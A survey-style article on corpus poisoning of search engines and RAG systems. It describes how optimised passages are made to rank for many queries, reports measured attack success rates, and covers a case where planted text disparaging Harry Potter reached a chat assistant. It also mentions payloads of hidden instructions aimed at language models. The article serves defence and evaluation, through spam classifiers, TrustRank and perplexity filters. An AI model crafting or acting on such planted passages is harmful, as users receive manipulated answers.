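# Defences against corpus poisoning in search engines

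## How injected documents reach search results

In corpus poisoning, an attacker manipulates search results by adding or altering documents in the corpus, the collection a search engine searches. A document planted there for this purpose is an injected document. The attacker leaves the search model unchanged, and a defence has to tell the planted documents from the legitimate ones.

### From a web page to a result

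Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers are programs that download pages and, according to an older explanation by Google, follow links from one page to the next. Indexing analyses what each page contains and stores the result. Serving matches a user's query against the index, which Google says covers hundreds of billions of webpages. Anyone can publish a page without permission, though no one can pay to have it indexed. Other corpora are just as open, since anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit.

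When a user submits a query, first-stage retrieval scores the indexed documents with a fast method and keeps the k best, called the top-k results. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and each candidate together, to reorder these results. A conventional engine displays the resulting list, while an answer engine passes the first few documents to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG systems usually split long documents into passages beforehand, so they often rank paragraphs rather than whole pages.

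A check can sit at several points along this path:

- Between crawling and indexing, it examines each document once, before any query exists. It has time, but it has to judge the entire corpus.
- Inside retrieval, it changes how the engine computes scores, so that a suspicious document gains less from whatever makes it suspicious.
- After retrieval or reranking, it examines perhaps ten documents, knows the query and can compare the documents with one another. It has to do this for every query, while the user waits.
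- Before answer writing, it can still keep a document away from the language model, even if the document has ranked first.

### Matching words and matching meanings

Lexical retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard formula, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones and limits what a document gains by repeating a word. It can miss relevant pages that use different words from the query, so a page about "automobile repair" may score nothing for "fixing a car".

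Dense retrieval tries to avoid this problem. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in many common models). The encoder is designed to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The engine computes the embeddings of all documents in advance and, when a query arrives, finds the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's.

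"Similar" has two usual definitions, and the difference matters for security. In a simple example where each embedding has only two numbers, the query is (0.6, 0.8). Document A, which answers the query, is (0.8, 0.6), and document B, which is off-topic, is (4, 0).

If a query has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), document A has (0.8, 0.6) and document B has (4, 0), the ranking depends on how similarity is measured. The dot product multiplies two embeddings position by position and adds up the results. A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and B scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.4, so B ranks first. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, so it depends only on the angle between them. The query and A both have length 1, so A still scores 0.96, but B has length 4 and scores 0.6, so A ranks first. Under the dot product, a document can therefore outrank one that is closer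 to the query in direction if its embedding is long enough.

### What counts as corpus poisoning

In corpus poisoning, the model ranks the injected documents but never learns from them, so the harm stops if the operator deletes them. The term is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself by tampering with the examples it learns from.

The line between corpus poisoning and ordinary search optimisation is less clear. A phone maker is optimising if it rewrites a page about battery life so that people asking about battery life can find it, and the page belongs in those results. It is poisoning the corpus if it gets an advertisement ranked for questions the advertisement does not answer. Web spammers did this long before dense retrieval.

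Attackers also inject documents for different purposes. *RAGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for answer engines, covers only factual corpus poisoning, where the planted passages contain fabricated facts meant to change an answer. It excludes passages that carry hidden instructions to the language model, floods of irrelevant passages that push out useful ones, and attempts to sway opinion on questions with no single answer. All of these attacks require the injected passages to be retrieved, but a check designed for one may be useless against another. For instance, a test for contradictory facts can do little when the injected text is gibberish.

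### The attack of 2023

Earlier work had shown that an attacker could craft a text to rank well for one query. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, aimed to craft a handful of passages that would surface for a broad range of queries, including ones the attacker had never seen.

The attacker looks for the passage whose embedding has the highest average dot product with the embeddings of a set of sample queries. That average equals the passage's dot product with the mean query embedding, so a single passage aimed at the middle of the group can score well with every query in it. Suppose two queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A passage at (3, 3) scores 3 with each, while a perfectly matched answer to the first query, at (1, 0), scores 1 with that query. With cosine similarity, the passage would score 0.71 and the answer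 1, so the passage would rank lower. To cover a wider range of queries, the attacker sorts them into groups and makes one passage for each group.

The researchers optimised passages of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) on one set of queries and tested them on another. They counted a query as a success if at least one injected passage appeared in the top 20 results. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions with a corpus of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, one injected passage succeeded on 84.2% of test queries against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples. With ten passages, the rate was 98.1%.

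Retrievers trained on pairs of questions and relevant passages were harder to mislead. A single injected passage had no effect on DPR, a well-known retriever of this kind, and 50 misled it on 18.8% of queries. With 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the corpus, every dense retriever in the test was misled on at least half the queries. The attack also worked on a corpus it wasn't designed for, as 50 passages made for Natural Questions misled Contriever on 94.1% of queries in a collection of financial questions.

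The passages were incoherent. One, made for a group of basketball questions, had "rookie", "russell" and "bulls" scattered among words unrelated to sport. Zhong and colleagues noted that the passages could be recognised by their improbable wording and unusually long embeddings, and each trait became the basis of a family of defences. They also tried a more realistic attack, fixing a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimising only the rest. Success against Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten, which is still high enough to be useful for spreading a slogan.

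BM25 was unaffected. Passages made for Contriever never reached its top 20, and when the researchers aimed the attack at BM25, their passages consisted of one repeated word, such as "what", and had a success rate of 0%. These results cover only broad attacks, so they don't show that lexical retrieval is safe. An attacker who knows the exact query can copy its words, and *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) reports a control experiment in which text made of repeated query terms became BM25's top hit.

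### Reruns and stronger attacks

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the 2023 code, which is based on HotFlip, a word-substitution method. The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions in percent, first as originally reported, then from the rerun.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
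| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

Li and colleagues largely reproduced the original results, with one large exception. For Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever further trained on the MS MARCO search dataset, one passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries, while the original study reported 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspected a typing error and had received no answer from the original team. They also tested an attack that requires no sample queries and instead aims the passages at the corpus's own contents. Against both versions of Contriever, injected passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus succeeded on more than 80%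 of queries in two small collections. The smaller collection has 8,674 documents, so 0.01% is a single passage.

Success rates depend heavily on how much legitimate text an injected passage competes with. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) reports a success rate of 80.92% against ANCE on Natural Questions with one passage, 15.24 percentage points above the older method. That implies a rate of about 66% for the older method, compared with 1% in the table. The rates probably differ because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full 2.7 million. Their results therefore show that one method beats the other, but are weak evidence of how well either would work against a search engine of realistic size.

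Results for Contriever do not generalise well to other retrievers. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tried the HotFlip attack on newer retrievers built from large language models. With 50 passages, the attack's highest success rate on any of three datasets was 99.5% for Contriever, compared with 43.8% for Linq, 11.0% for Qwen3 and 0% for GTE.

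A low success rate against newer retrievers may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust retriever, and stronger attacks exist. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) built one in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, presented at the ACM security conference CCS in 2025, and tested it mainly on nine popular retrievers. In a further test, a small Qwen3 embedding model was about as easy to attack as the average of those nine. The older method also had an unrealistic advantage because it controlled the tokens that enter the model. A real attacker can only publish text, which the model may split into different tokens, making the attack much less effective.

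In this threat model, the attacker wants a passage to rank high and to carry a message of the attacker's choosing. The attacker can add a few passages to the corpus and knows the retriever's internal parameters, but cannot read the corpus or change the model. The attacker's knowledge of the queries varies.

A single injected passage ranked first every time, on all nine retrievers, when the attacker knew the exact query. When the attacker had no particular target, 100 passages injected into MS MARCO's corpus of 8.8 million reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

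In the intermediate case, which is closest to what a propagandist or advertiser would want, the attacker picks a concept, such as Harry Potter, and has a sample of queries about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this attack on eight concepts by injecting ten passages, about one in every 900,000 in the corpus, and running queries that were not in the attacker's sample. On six of the nine retrievers, an injected passage appeared in the top ten results for more than half of these queries on average.

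Two case studies tested this kind of attack in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers invented a phone brand and added ten copies of a plain advertisement for it to MS MARCO. The advertisement never appeared in the top ten for questions about buying a phone. After they optimised the ten passages, the brand appeared for 76.2% of the held-back questions, about as often as the iPhone, which nearly 115,000 passages mention. In the other, they hid ten passages disparaging Harry Potter in the text of the seven novels and loaded the books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat program with retrieval. The passages had been optimised on web queries, not for these books, but at least one reached the language model for 65% of 20 test questions. Only 35% of the answers turned negative about the character, so retrieving a hostile passage did not always change the answer.

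### What an attacker knows

Most of these results assume a white-box attacker, who has the retriever's parameters and can calculate how each change to a text would alter its score. This is plausible because many search products use retrievers that anyone can download. MiniLM, the default in OpenWebUI, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025.

A black-box attacker lacks the target model's parameters. The weakest black-box attack blindly reuses passages made for another retriever, and these almost never work. In the 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues injected passages made for each of eight retrievers into the corpora of the others, and every success rate stayed below 1%. An attacker who can submit texts to the target model and observe the resulting embeddings or scores has far more information to work with.

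*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, includes a test with ten passages in MS MARCO aimed at queries about one subject. Success rates were 72% to 76% against two target models, one of them an OpenAI embedding model that outsiders can use only through its API. Gupta (2026) used only similarity scores to make strings of visible gibberish, each aimed at one query and containing none of its words. Across seven collections and five retrievers, the strings' average score exceeded that of the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations. The gibberish outscored that passage on 19.1% to 99.2% of queries, depending on the combination. BM25 ranked the strings first in only 1.9% of the control runs. ColBERTv2, which compares a query and a document piece by piece instead of as two single embeddings, was also more resistant, scoring the relevant passage higher in five of the seven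 collections.

An attacker who knows the retriever may not know the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. For example, if the operator discards passages with improbable wording, an adaptive attacker looks for a passage that both ranks high and reads smoothly. The success rates in this section come from attacks on systems with no defence. If a defence catches every passage from these attacks, that shows only that it works against attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

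### The arithmetic of rare documents

A check's true-positive rate is the share of injected documents that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged document was actually injected depends on both rates and on how rare injected documents are.

If ten passages were injected into the MS MARCO corpus, which has 8,841,823 passages, a check with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag eight of them, along with about 88,400 legitimate passages. Only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. A human reviewer would give up, and automatic deletion would remove tens of thousands of legitimate passages along with the eight injected ones. To reduce false flags to ten, the number of injected passages, the check would need a false-positive rate of roughly one in 900,000.

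The same check can instead run at the end of the pipeline, on ten retrieved results. If all ten are legitimate, it wrongly removes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 documents per query on average, or one every ten queries. Few users would notice, particularly if the eleventh result moves up to fill the gap. If one of the ten is an injected passage, the check removes it four times out of five.

Most of the flags may still be wrong. If one query in a thousand retrieves an injected passage, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. But a mistake now gives one user a slightly poorer list of results instead of removing a document for everyone. The calculation assumes that the check errs as often on retrieved documents as on the whole corpus. That assumption needs to be tested, because the documents that rank high for a query are not a random sample.

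An operator can also set the threshold so that the check flags no known legitimate document. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this when they tested defences, using the most extreme value found among legitimate passages. This eliminates false alarms, at least for the documents used to set the threshold, but an attacker can evade the check with any document that stays below it.

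## How web search engines detect spam and manipulated pages

Search engine operators have dealt with planted pages, which they call web spam, for almost as long as the web has existed. Google and Microsoft publish detailed rules on what counts as spam but say very little about how they find it. Most public knowledge of detection methods therefore comes from research papers, and outsiders can often only guess whether a search engine uses a particular method.

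### What counts as web spam

In Google's spam policies, spam means techniques that deceive users or manipulate the search system into featuring content prominently. The main kinds are:

- **Keyword stuffing** fills a page with words that people search for, often in lists or repeated until the text sounds unnatural.
- **Hidden text** is there for the search engine but not for visitors, for example white letters on a white background or a font size of zero.
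- **Cloaking** shows the crawler a different page from the one users see. A site might show search engines a page about travel and show visitors a page about discount drugs.
- **Link spam** consists of links that someone buys, trades or generates automatically to make a page look more important than it is.
- **Scaled content abuse** is the mass production of pages, with or without AI, mainly to gain rankings and not to help anyone.

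*Adversarial Web Search*, a survey by Castillo and Davison (2011), distinguishes boosting techniques, which raise a page's rank, from hiding techniques, which conceal the boosting. The two work well together. For example, the gibberish passages that Zhong and colleagues made would puzzle human visitors, but a page can hide them by displaying them as white text on a white background.

A search engine can look for hidden text and cloaking without judging what the text says. To find hidden text, it can render the page as a browser would and compare the visible words with the words in the code. To find cloaking, it can download the page twice, once as its crawler and once posing as an ordinary visitor, and compare the copies. Both comparisons produce false alarms. The first can flag collapsible sections and text meant only for screen readers, which Google permits, and the second can flag a news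 site's front page that changed between downloads.

The definition is harder to apply when a page is useful. Suppose a plumber writes a clear guide to fixing a dripping tap in order to rank in search results, and titles it with the question as people type it into a search engine. Castillo and Davison quote a test that Perkins proposed in 2001, which exempts "anything that would still be done if search engines did not exist". That exemption doesn't cover the title, because the plumber would have had no reason to choose it without search engines. But Perkins also exempts anything a search engine has permitted in writing, and Google (2026) has published a guide to optimising websites for its AI features, so the plumber's guide is not spam.

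A good website can still break a search engine's spam rules. Castillo and Davison treat spam and quality as separate scales, citing Google's temporary removal of bmw.de and ricoh.de from its index in 2006. Google's definition of spam now reflects this separation. Until March 2025, Google defined spam in its policies as a type of web content. Since then, it has defined spam as a set of techniques (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content*, 2025).

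Corpus poisoning may involve only a false claim in plain prose on an ordinary page, with no keyword stuffing, hidden content or bought links. Google's current definition of spam covers such a claim if the author wrote it to manipulate an AI answer, but the text may give no sign of that purpose.

### Classifiers that examine page content

The best-documented way to detect spam from the page alone is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pages into spam and non-spam. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, built one with data from MSN Search, then Microsoft's search engine. They took a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages from 105 million that its crawler had collected in August 2004, labelled each by hand, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam.

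The researchers then looked for measurable properties that were more common in spam. One was repetition, which they measured by compressing each page. A compression program stores a repeated stretch of text as a short reference to the first copy, so a repetitive page shrinks more. A page of 10,000 bytes that shrinks to 2,500 has a compression ratio of 4. The median page had a ratio of 2.1, and 70% of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam. This was the best single test, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam, because few pages are that repetitive.

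Other tests were based on words. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not. Every sampled page with an average word length of ten letters was spam, often because spammers had run words together, as in "freepictures", to match queries typed without spaces. The team also counted how often each sequence of three words on a page occurred in the whole collection. Spam was more common at both extremes, because random words form very rare sequences and repetitive pages contain unusually frequent ones. The perplexity filters now proposed against corpus poisoning use a similar test.

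To combine the tests, the researchers trained a decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the tree classified a page as non-spam if it was made up of fairly common five-word sequences and contained few of the 1,000 most popular words. On pages left out of its training, the tree had a true-positive rate of 82.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Boosting, which trains several trees in turn and gives more weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong, improved these rates to 86.2% and 1.3%.

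The boosted classifier was right about 91.1% of the pages it flagged as spam. That figure depends on spam being common, at roughly one page in seven. Injected passages are far rarer, so if an operator ran the classifier over a whole corpus to find them, nearly all the flags would be wrong. The classifier was also trained on web pages from 2004, so it would probably recognise optimised passages less reliably than it recognised the spam of that time.

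The economics of web spam also made it easier to detect. Castillo and Davison cite estimates from 2005 that a spammer earned a few dollars per sale through shopping affiliate programs and about six dollars per sale of Viagra. Because so few visitors bought anything, a spammer needed millions of page views to stay profitable. This encouraged spammers to mass-produce pages, which left patterns that a classifier could use. By contrast, someone who wants to change one answer in an answer engine may need only a single passage, which they can write by hand.

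Ntoulas and colleagues did not test their classifier against spammers who knew about it, but they did anticipate some evasion. One of their tests measured what share of a page's words were very common, such as "a". A spammer could pass it by repeating a single common word, they noted, so they added a second test for the variety of common words. In 2020 Google said that its language systems could not detect unhelpful pages from content alone, because a poor page may contain the right words and phrases. According to DT Next's *Google detects 25 billion spammy pages daily in Search* (2020), the company found the signs of spam in spammers' behaviour instead.

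### Trust that spreads along links

Search engines use links from other pages as evidence about a page. PageRank, the algorithm on which Google's founders built their engine, treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages with high scores. According to Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*, spammers responded by paying one another for links. Castillo and Davison describe a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had reached their positions through link manipulation.

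TrustRank is a variant of PageRank designed to resist link spam. People first choose a small set of seed pages that they have checked and trust. Only the seeds receive fresh trust. Every page then passes on a fixed share of its trust, usually 85%, split equally among the pages it links to. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

Take four pages. A is a newspaper and the only seed, B is a library, C is a forum and D is a spam shop. A links to B and C, and both link back to A. D also links to A in the hope of looking respectable, but no page links to D. If each letter stands for that page's trust, the final scores satisfy:

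- A = 0.15 + 0.85 × (B + C + D)
- B = 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.85 × A/2
- D = 0

Substituting the last three lines into the first gives A = 0.15 + 0.7225 × A, so A is 0.54, while B and C are 0.23 each. D gets nothing, since linking to a trusted page earns no trust. Ordinary PageRank divides the 0.15 equally among all pages, so D would receive 0.0375 even with no links pointing to it. A spammer could create thousands of such pages and point them at one target, but with TrustRank those pages would have no trust to pass on.

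Suppose the owner of D posts a link to the shop in a discussion on C. C then splits its trust between A and D, which changes the scores.

| Page | Nobody links to D | The forum links to D |
|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper (seed) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| B, library | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| C, forum | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| D, spam shop | 0.00 | 0.09 |

One comment gives the spam shop more than 40% of the library's trust. Google's policies list optimised links in forum comments as link spam. A forum can defend against this by marking visitors' links with an attribute meant to stop search engines from giving ranking credit for them.

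Some evidence suggests that links alone can expose spam. *Web Spam Detection* reports that a classifier using only link data was as precise as the best classifiers based on page content. The study examined TrustRank alongside PageRank and several other link measures, so the result does not show how well TrustRank works alone. There is also no public confirmation that a major engine uses TrustRank. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* says that Bing judges a site's reputation partly by the kinds of websites that link to it, which is the same general idea, but it does not name an algorithm.

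### Usage signals and human review

Bing also ranks pages by user engagement, which Microsoft lists third among its ranking factors, after relevance and quality. Bing records which results people click, whether they stay on the page or quickly return, and whether they rephrase the query. If most visitors leave a page within seconds, it is probably not what they wanted, however well its text matches the query.

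Signals from user behaviour arrive late, because a page has to appear in the results before anyone can click it. Castillo and Davison add that spammers can pose as ordinary users and produce false clicks. Answer engines weaken these signals further, because someone who reads a generated answer may never open the pages behind it, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to rephrase the question.

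Human reviewers handle some of what the automated systems miss. At Google, a reviewer who finds a violation can impose a manual action, which lowers a site's rank or removes it from the results. Google says it tries to alert the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. Since April 2026, reports from the public may also lead to a manual action, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*.

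Microsoft can remove or demote spam pages on Bing, and their owners can appeal against a removal. Microsoft also says that when someone is manipulating the results for a topic or exploiting a data void (a subject on which little reliable material exists), Bing keeps the pages in its index but adjusts the ranking so that only people who clearly want that material are likely to see it. This suits corpus poisoning better than deletion does, because a legitimate page demoted by mistake remains available to people who look for it.

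### What Google and Microsoft disclose

Google's main automated defence is SpamBrain, which it describes as an AI-based spam-prevention system. Google has used it since 2018 but did not name it publicly until 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022). Google also says its spam-fighting systems use machine learning and large language models. It has not published SpamBrain's design or signals, saying that too much detail would help spammers.

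The published figures for spam volume are old. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* reported that the company found more than 25 billion spammy pages a day in 2019, and the figure for 2020 was 40 billion. Google's public explanation still gives 40 billion a day, now without a year, but an earlier version of the page dated the figure to 2020.

Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as when it launched. Google also credited SpamBrain with keeping more than 99% of visits from search free of spam. It said that better training on hacked pages had improved the detection of hacked sites tenfold, and that it could now recognise more spam during crawling and leave it out of the index.

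None of these figures is an error rate. A fivefold rise in detections could mean that SpamBrain improved, that there was more spam to find, or both. A tenfold improvement is hard to interpret without the starting point. The 99% figure counts visits, so it mostly reflects popular sites, and a visit to a poisoned page that nobody noticed would presumably count as spam-free. Google had also been making the same claim since 2019. Microsoft's account of Bing contains no spam volumes or error rates.

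Both companies extended their written rules to AI-generated answers in 2026. On 15 May, Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* observed that this applied existing rules to AI answers and created no new ones. Google still accepts text written with AI, although publishing many such pages without adding value may count as scaled content abuse.

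Microsoft rewrote Bing's guidelines in February to cover its Copilot assistant, Search Engine Journal reported. The rule on keyword stuffing now extends to "artificially engineered language" meant to trigger citations or AI responses. The guidelines also now have a full section on prompt injection, the planting of text that a language model may follow as an instruction. Under an earlier rule, offending sites already risked demotion or removal, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*.

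Google also began updates to its spam detection on 24 March, 24 June and 18 August 2026, according to its status page. The last one applied to all languages and finished on 21 August, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026), which does not specify the kind of spam targeted. A site that loses rank in such an update may take months to recover, because Google's systems have to learn that it now follows the rules.

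### A single poisoned passage on a trusted site

Most of these defences judge whole pages or whole sites, but an attacker could add a single paragraph to a long, legitimate page on a well-regarded site, by hacking the site or posting in a section open to the public. Google's policies cover both methods, as hacked content and user-generated spam. The table shows what each signal could do against such a paragraph, and how much of the signal would still be usable in a private index, such as a company's search system for its own files. The entries are inferences from how the signals work, not test results.

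| Signal | One passage on a trusted site | Private document index |
|---|---|---|
| Page-level wording tests | Weak, because the rest of the page looks normal | Available |
| Hidden-text check | Works only if the attacker hid the passage | Available if the system keeps the original layout |
| Cloaking check | Works only if the crawler gets a different version | Usually absent, as there is only one copy |
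| Trust along links | Favours the attacker | Usually absent, as few files link to one another |
| Usage signals | Weak, because readers still find the page useful | Sparse, with few users and few clicks |
| Reports and manual review | Works if someone notices the passage | Absent unless the operator sets it up |

A long page can hide a short insertion from the compression test. Suppose a page of 6,000 bytes compresses to 3,000, a ratio of 2. An attacker then adds 300 bytes of jumbled words, which compress poorly, to only 200 bytes. The ratio falls to 6,300 / 3,200, or about 1.97, which is slightly further from the spam range. An operator could test each paragraph separately, and answer engines already split pages into passages. But a paragraph has much less text to measure, and Ntoulas and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on whole pages.

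Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so a poisoned page can start with a reputation its author did not earn. Google's site reputation policy limits one abuse of this presumption, in which a site publishes outside material mainly to lend it the site's ranking. Under the rules of August 2026 for the European Economic Area, Google may treat the section containing such material as separate from the main site and rank it on its own merits. But the policy does not prohibit forums and comment sections as such, and those are where a stranger can most easily add a passage.

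The existing defences look most useful against passages that hackers have hidden in a page, because both the break-in and the concealment may leave traces. To catch a visible, well-written paragraph, the engine would have to judge its content. There is no public evidence of how often Google or Bing catches either kind of passage, or how often they penalise legitimate pages in the process.

Private indexes lack most of the web's signals, but their operators can control who adds documents. Castillo and Davison note that social media sites can prevent some spam because they control what their users do. These sites can, for instance, limit how fast people post and ban those who cause trouble. A company can go further by restricting uploads to named employees and recording who added each file. These controls don't protect against text in customer emails, supplier documents or copies of web pages,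 which outsiders write and an authorised process adds, so the operator has to examine the content of those documents.

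## Detecting unnatural wording with perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes documents whose wording a language model predicts too poorly. This can catch passages optimised against a dense retriever, which usually read like incoherent strings of words, unlike most legitimate documents. The filter needs no query, links or record of earlier attacks, so an operator can run it on a company's private files as easily as on web pages, before they enter the index.

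### How to calculate perplexity

A language model works through a text from left to right and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" should get a high probability and "towels" a very low one. To score a finished document, the filter looks up the probability of each token that actually came next. If the document has N tokens with the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

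perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4, their product is 0.01. The reciprocal is 100, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. If each of the four tokens has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. Taking the root keeps long and short texts comparable, because otherwise every extra token would raise the score.

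Some studies report the average log-likelihood instead, which is the mean of the logarithms of the same probabilities. It ranks documents in the opposite order, so a filter can use either measure.

A perplexity value is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. Models learn from different texts, split words into tokens differently and vary in how well they predict text. A threshold of 50 may be sensible with one model and far too strict with another.

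### Why optimised passages score high

The HotFlip method used by Zhong and colleagues starts from a real passage and replaces its tokens one at a time, in 5,000 steps for a passage of 50 tokens. It picks each replacement for its effect on the passage's embedding, regardless of whether it fits the tokens around it. One resulting passage, aimed at questions such as how many Finger Lakes there are in New York State, includes the words "ceilings spa good view view more please wi towels".

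Replacing tokens in a document sharply raises its perplexity. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) scored several kinds of altered text with a small Llama model. Replacing 30% of a document's tokens at random produced average perplexities between about 1,600 and 10,300 on six test sets. Documents made with HotFlip averaged between about 6,000 and 59,000.

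But perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so a short unnatural passage can raise it only slightly. Suppose a paragraph of 90 tokens has a perplexity of 30, and an attacker adds ten tokens with a probability of 0.001 each. The ten tokens have a perplexity of 1,000 by themselves, but the perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 43.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides an injected document into a payload, such as a hidden instruction to the language model, and a short trigger that serves only to get the document retrieved. As few as ten optimised tokens could be enough for the trigger. The attack achieved near-perfect retrieval on 11 collections with eight embedding models, including commercial ones that the researchers could use only through an API.

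The operator could respond by scoring every run of ten tokens separately and judging the document by its worst run. In the example above, the trigger would then stand out with its full score of 1,000. But a serial number, a chemical name or a postal address in a legitimate document might stand out too. A text of 100 tokens also contains 91 such runs, so it has 91 chances of a false alarm instead of one.

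### Early success with GPT-2

In 2023, perplexity filtering looked like an easy defence against corpus poisoning. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without special training to score Wikipedia passages and ten of the passages they had optimised against the retriever Contriever. The average log-likelihoods separated the two groups almost perfectly.

The test was small, and the researchers reported it as a chart of two distributions, without a threshold or error rates. It therefore doesn't show how many legitimate passages a filter would have flagged along with the ten injected ones. Zhong and colleagues expected the advantage to be temporary, since an attacker could also optimise for natural wording.

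### The 2023 detection benchmark

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison, using attacks that are harder to spot. In its benchmark, the attacker alters an existing document that ranks between 51st and 1,000th for a query so that a reranker moves it up. Most of the original text stays, so the document contains less strange wording than a passage made entirely of gibberish.

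The benchmark includes three such attacks. PRADA replaces important words with synonyms. PAT adds a few trigger tokens, chosen partly for fluency, to the start of the document. IDEM uses a language model to write a sentence that connects the query with the document, then inserts it. The researchers applied all three to passages from MS MARCO and kept only the altered versions that ranked higher than the originals.

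They tested four kinds of detector:

- **Term spamicity** estimates how likely a document is to be stuffed with search terms. It relies mainly on how often each word appears in the document and how rare the word is elsewhere.
- **Perplexity** came from GPT-2.
- **Linguistic acceptability** is a judgement of grammar. The detector was a RoBERTa language model that had learned from sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable.
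- **Trained classifiers** learned directly from original and altered documents. The researchers built them from RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT.

The table shows the percentage of documents that each detector classified correctly. The test set pairs every altered document with its original, so guessing would score 50%. For the first three detectors, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on training examples of all three attacks. The classifier rows are for RoBERTa without access to the query.

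| Detector | PRADA (synonyms) | PAT (trigger tokens) | IDEM (connecting sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamicity | 48.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Perplexity | 74.5 | 59.7 | 50.8 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 80.9 | 80.3 | 58.7 |
| Classifier trained on all three attacks | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 |
| Classifier trained on PRADA only | 99.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Classifier trained on PAT only | 55.6 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
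| Classifier trained on IDEM only | 49.7 | 54.6 | 96.9 |

Perplexity worked moderately well against clumsy synonyms but no better than chance against IDEM, which adds whole sentences written by a language model. Over all three attacks, it caught 49.3% of the altered documents and wrongly flagged 26.5% of the originals. The grammar test was more reliable, with an overall accuracy of 73.1%, but it also performed poorly on IDEM's sentences. Term spamicity did best on those sentences, probably because they add more of the query's words to the document.

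The trained classifiers were excellent at recognising attacks they had seen but almost useless against others. The one trained only on PRADA caught 0.39% of the documents altered by PAT and none of those altered by IDEM. Operators can train a classifier on published attacks, but they have no examples of attacks that are still secret. Perplexity and grammar tests at least need no such examples.

Chen and colleagues then measured how each detector affected search results. For each query, BM25 retrieved up to 1,000 candidates, at most three of them altered. They filtered these candidates with the detector and let the reranker sort the rest. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant document is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, or 0 if there is none in the top ten. The final score is the average over all queries.

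The attacks lowered this score from 0.392 to 0.360. The perplexity filter, with the same threshold as in the table, lowered it further to 0.273, a drop more than twice as large as the one the attacks caused. The filter discarded an average of 0.31 relevant documents per query, in a collection where most queries have only one. The score fell to 0.304 with the grammar test and to 0.122 with term spamicity.

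Under these attacks, search results were best with a perplexity threshold of 472 instead of 44. At that setting the score stayed at 0.360, but the filter caught only 1.2% of the altered documents, so it was practically switched off.

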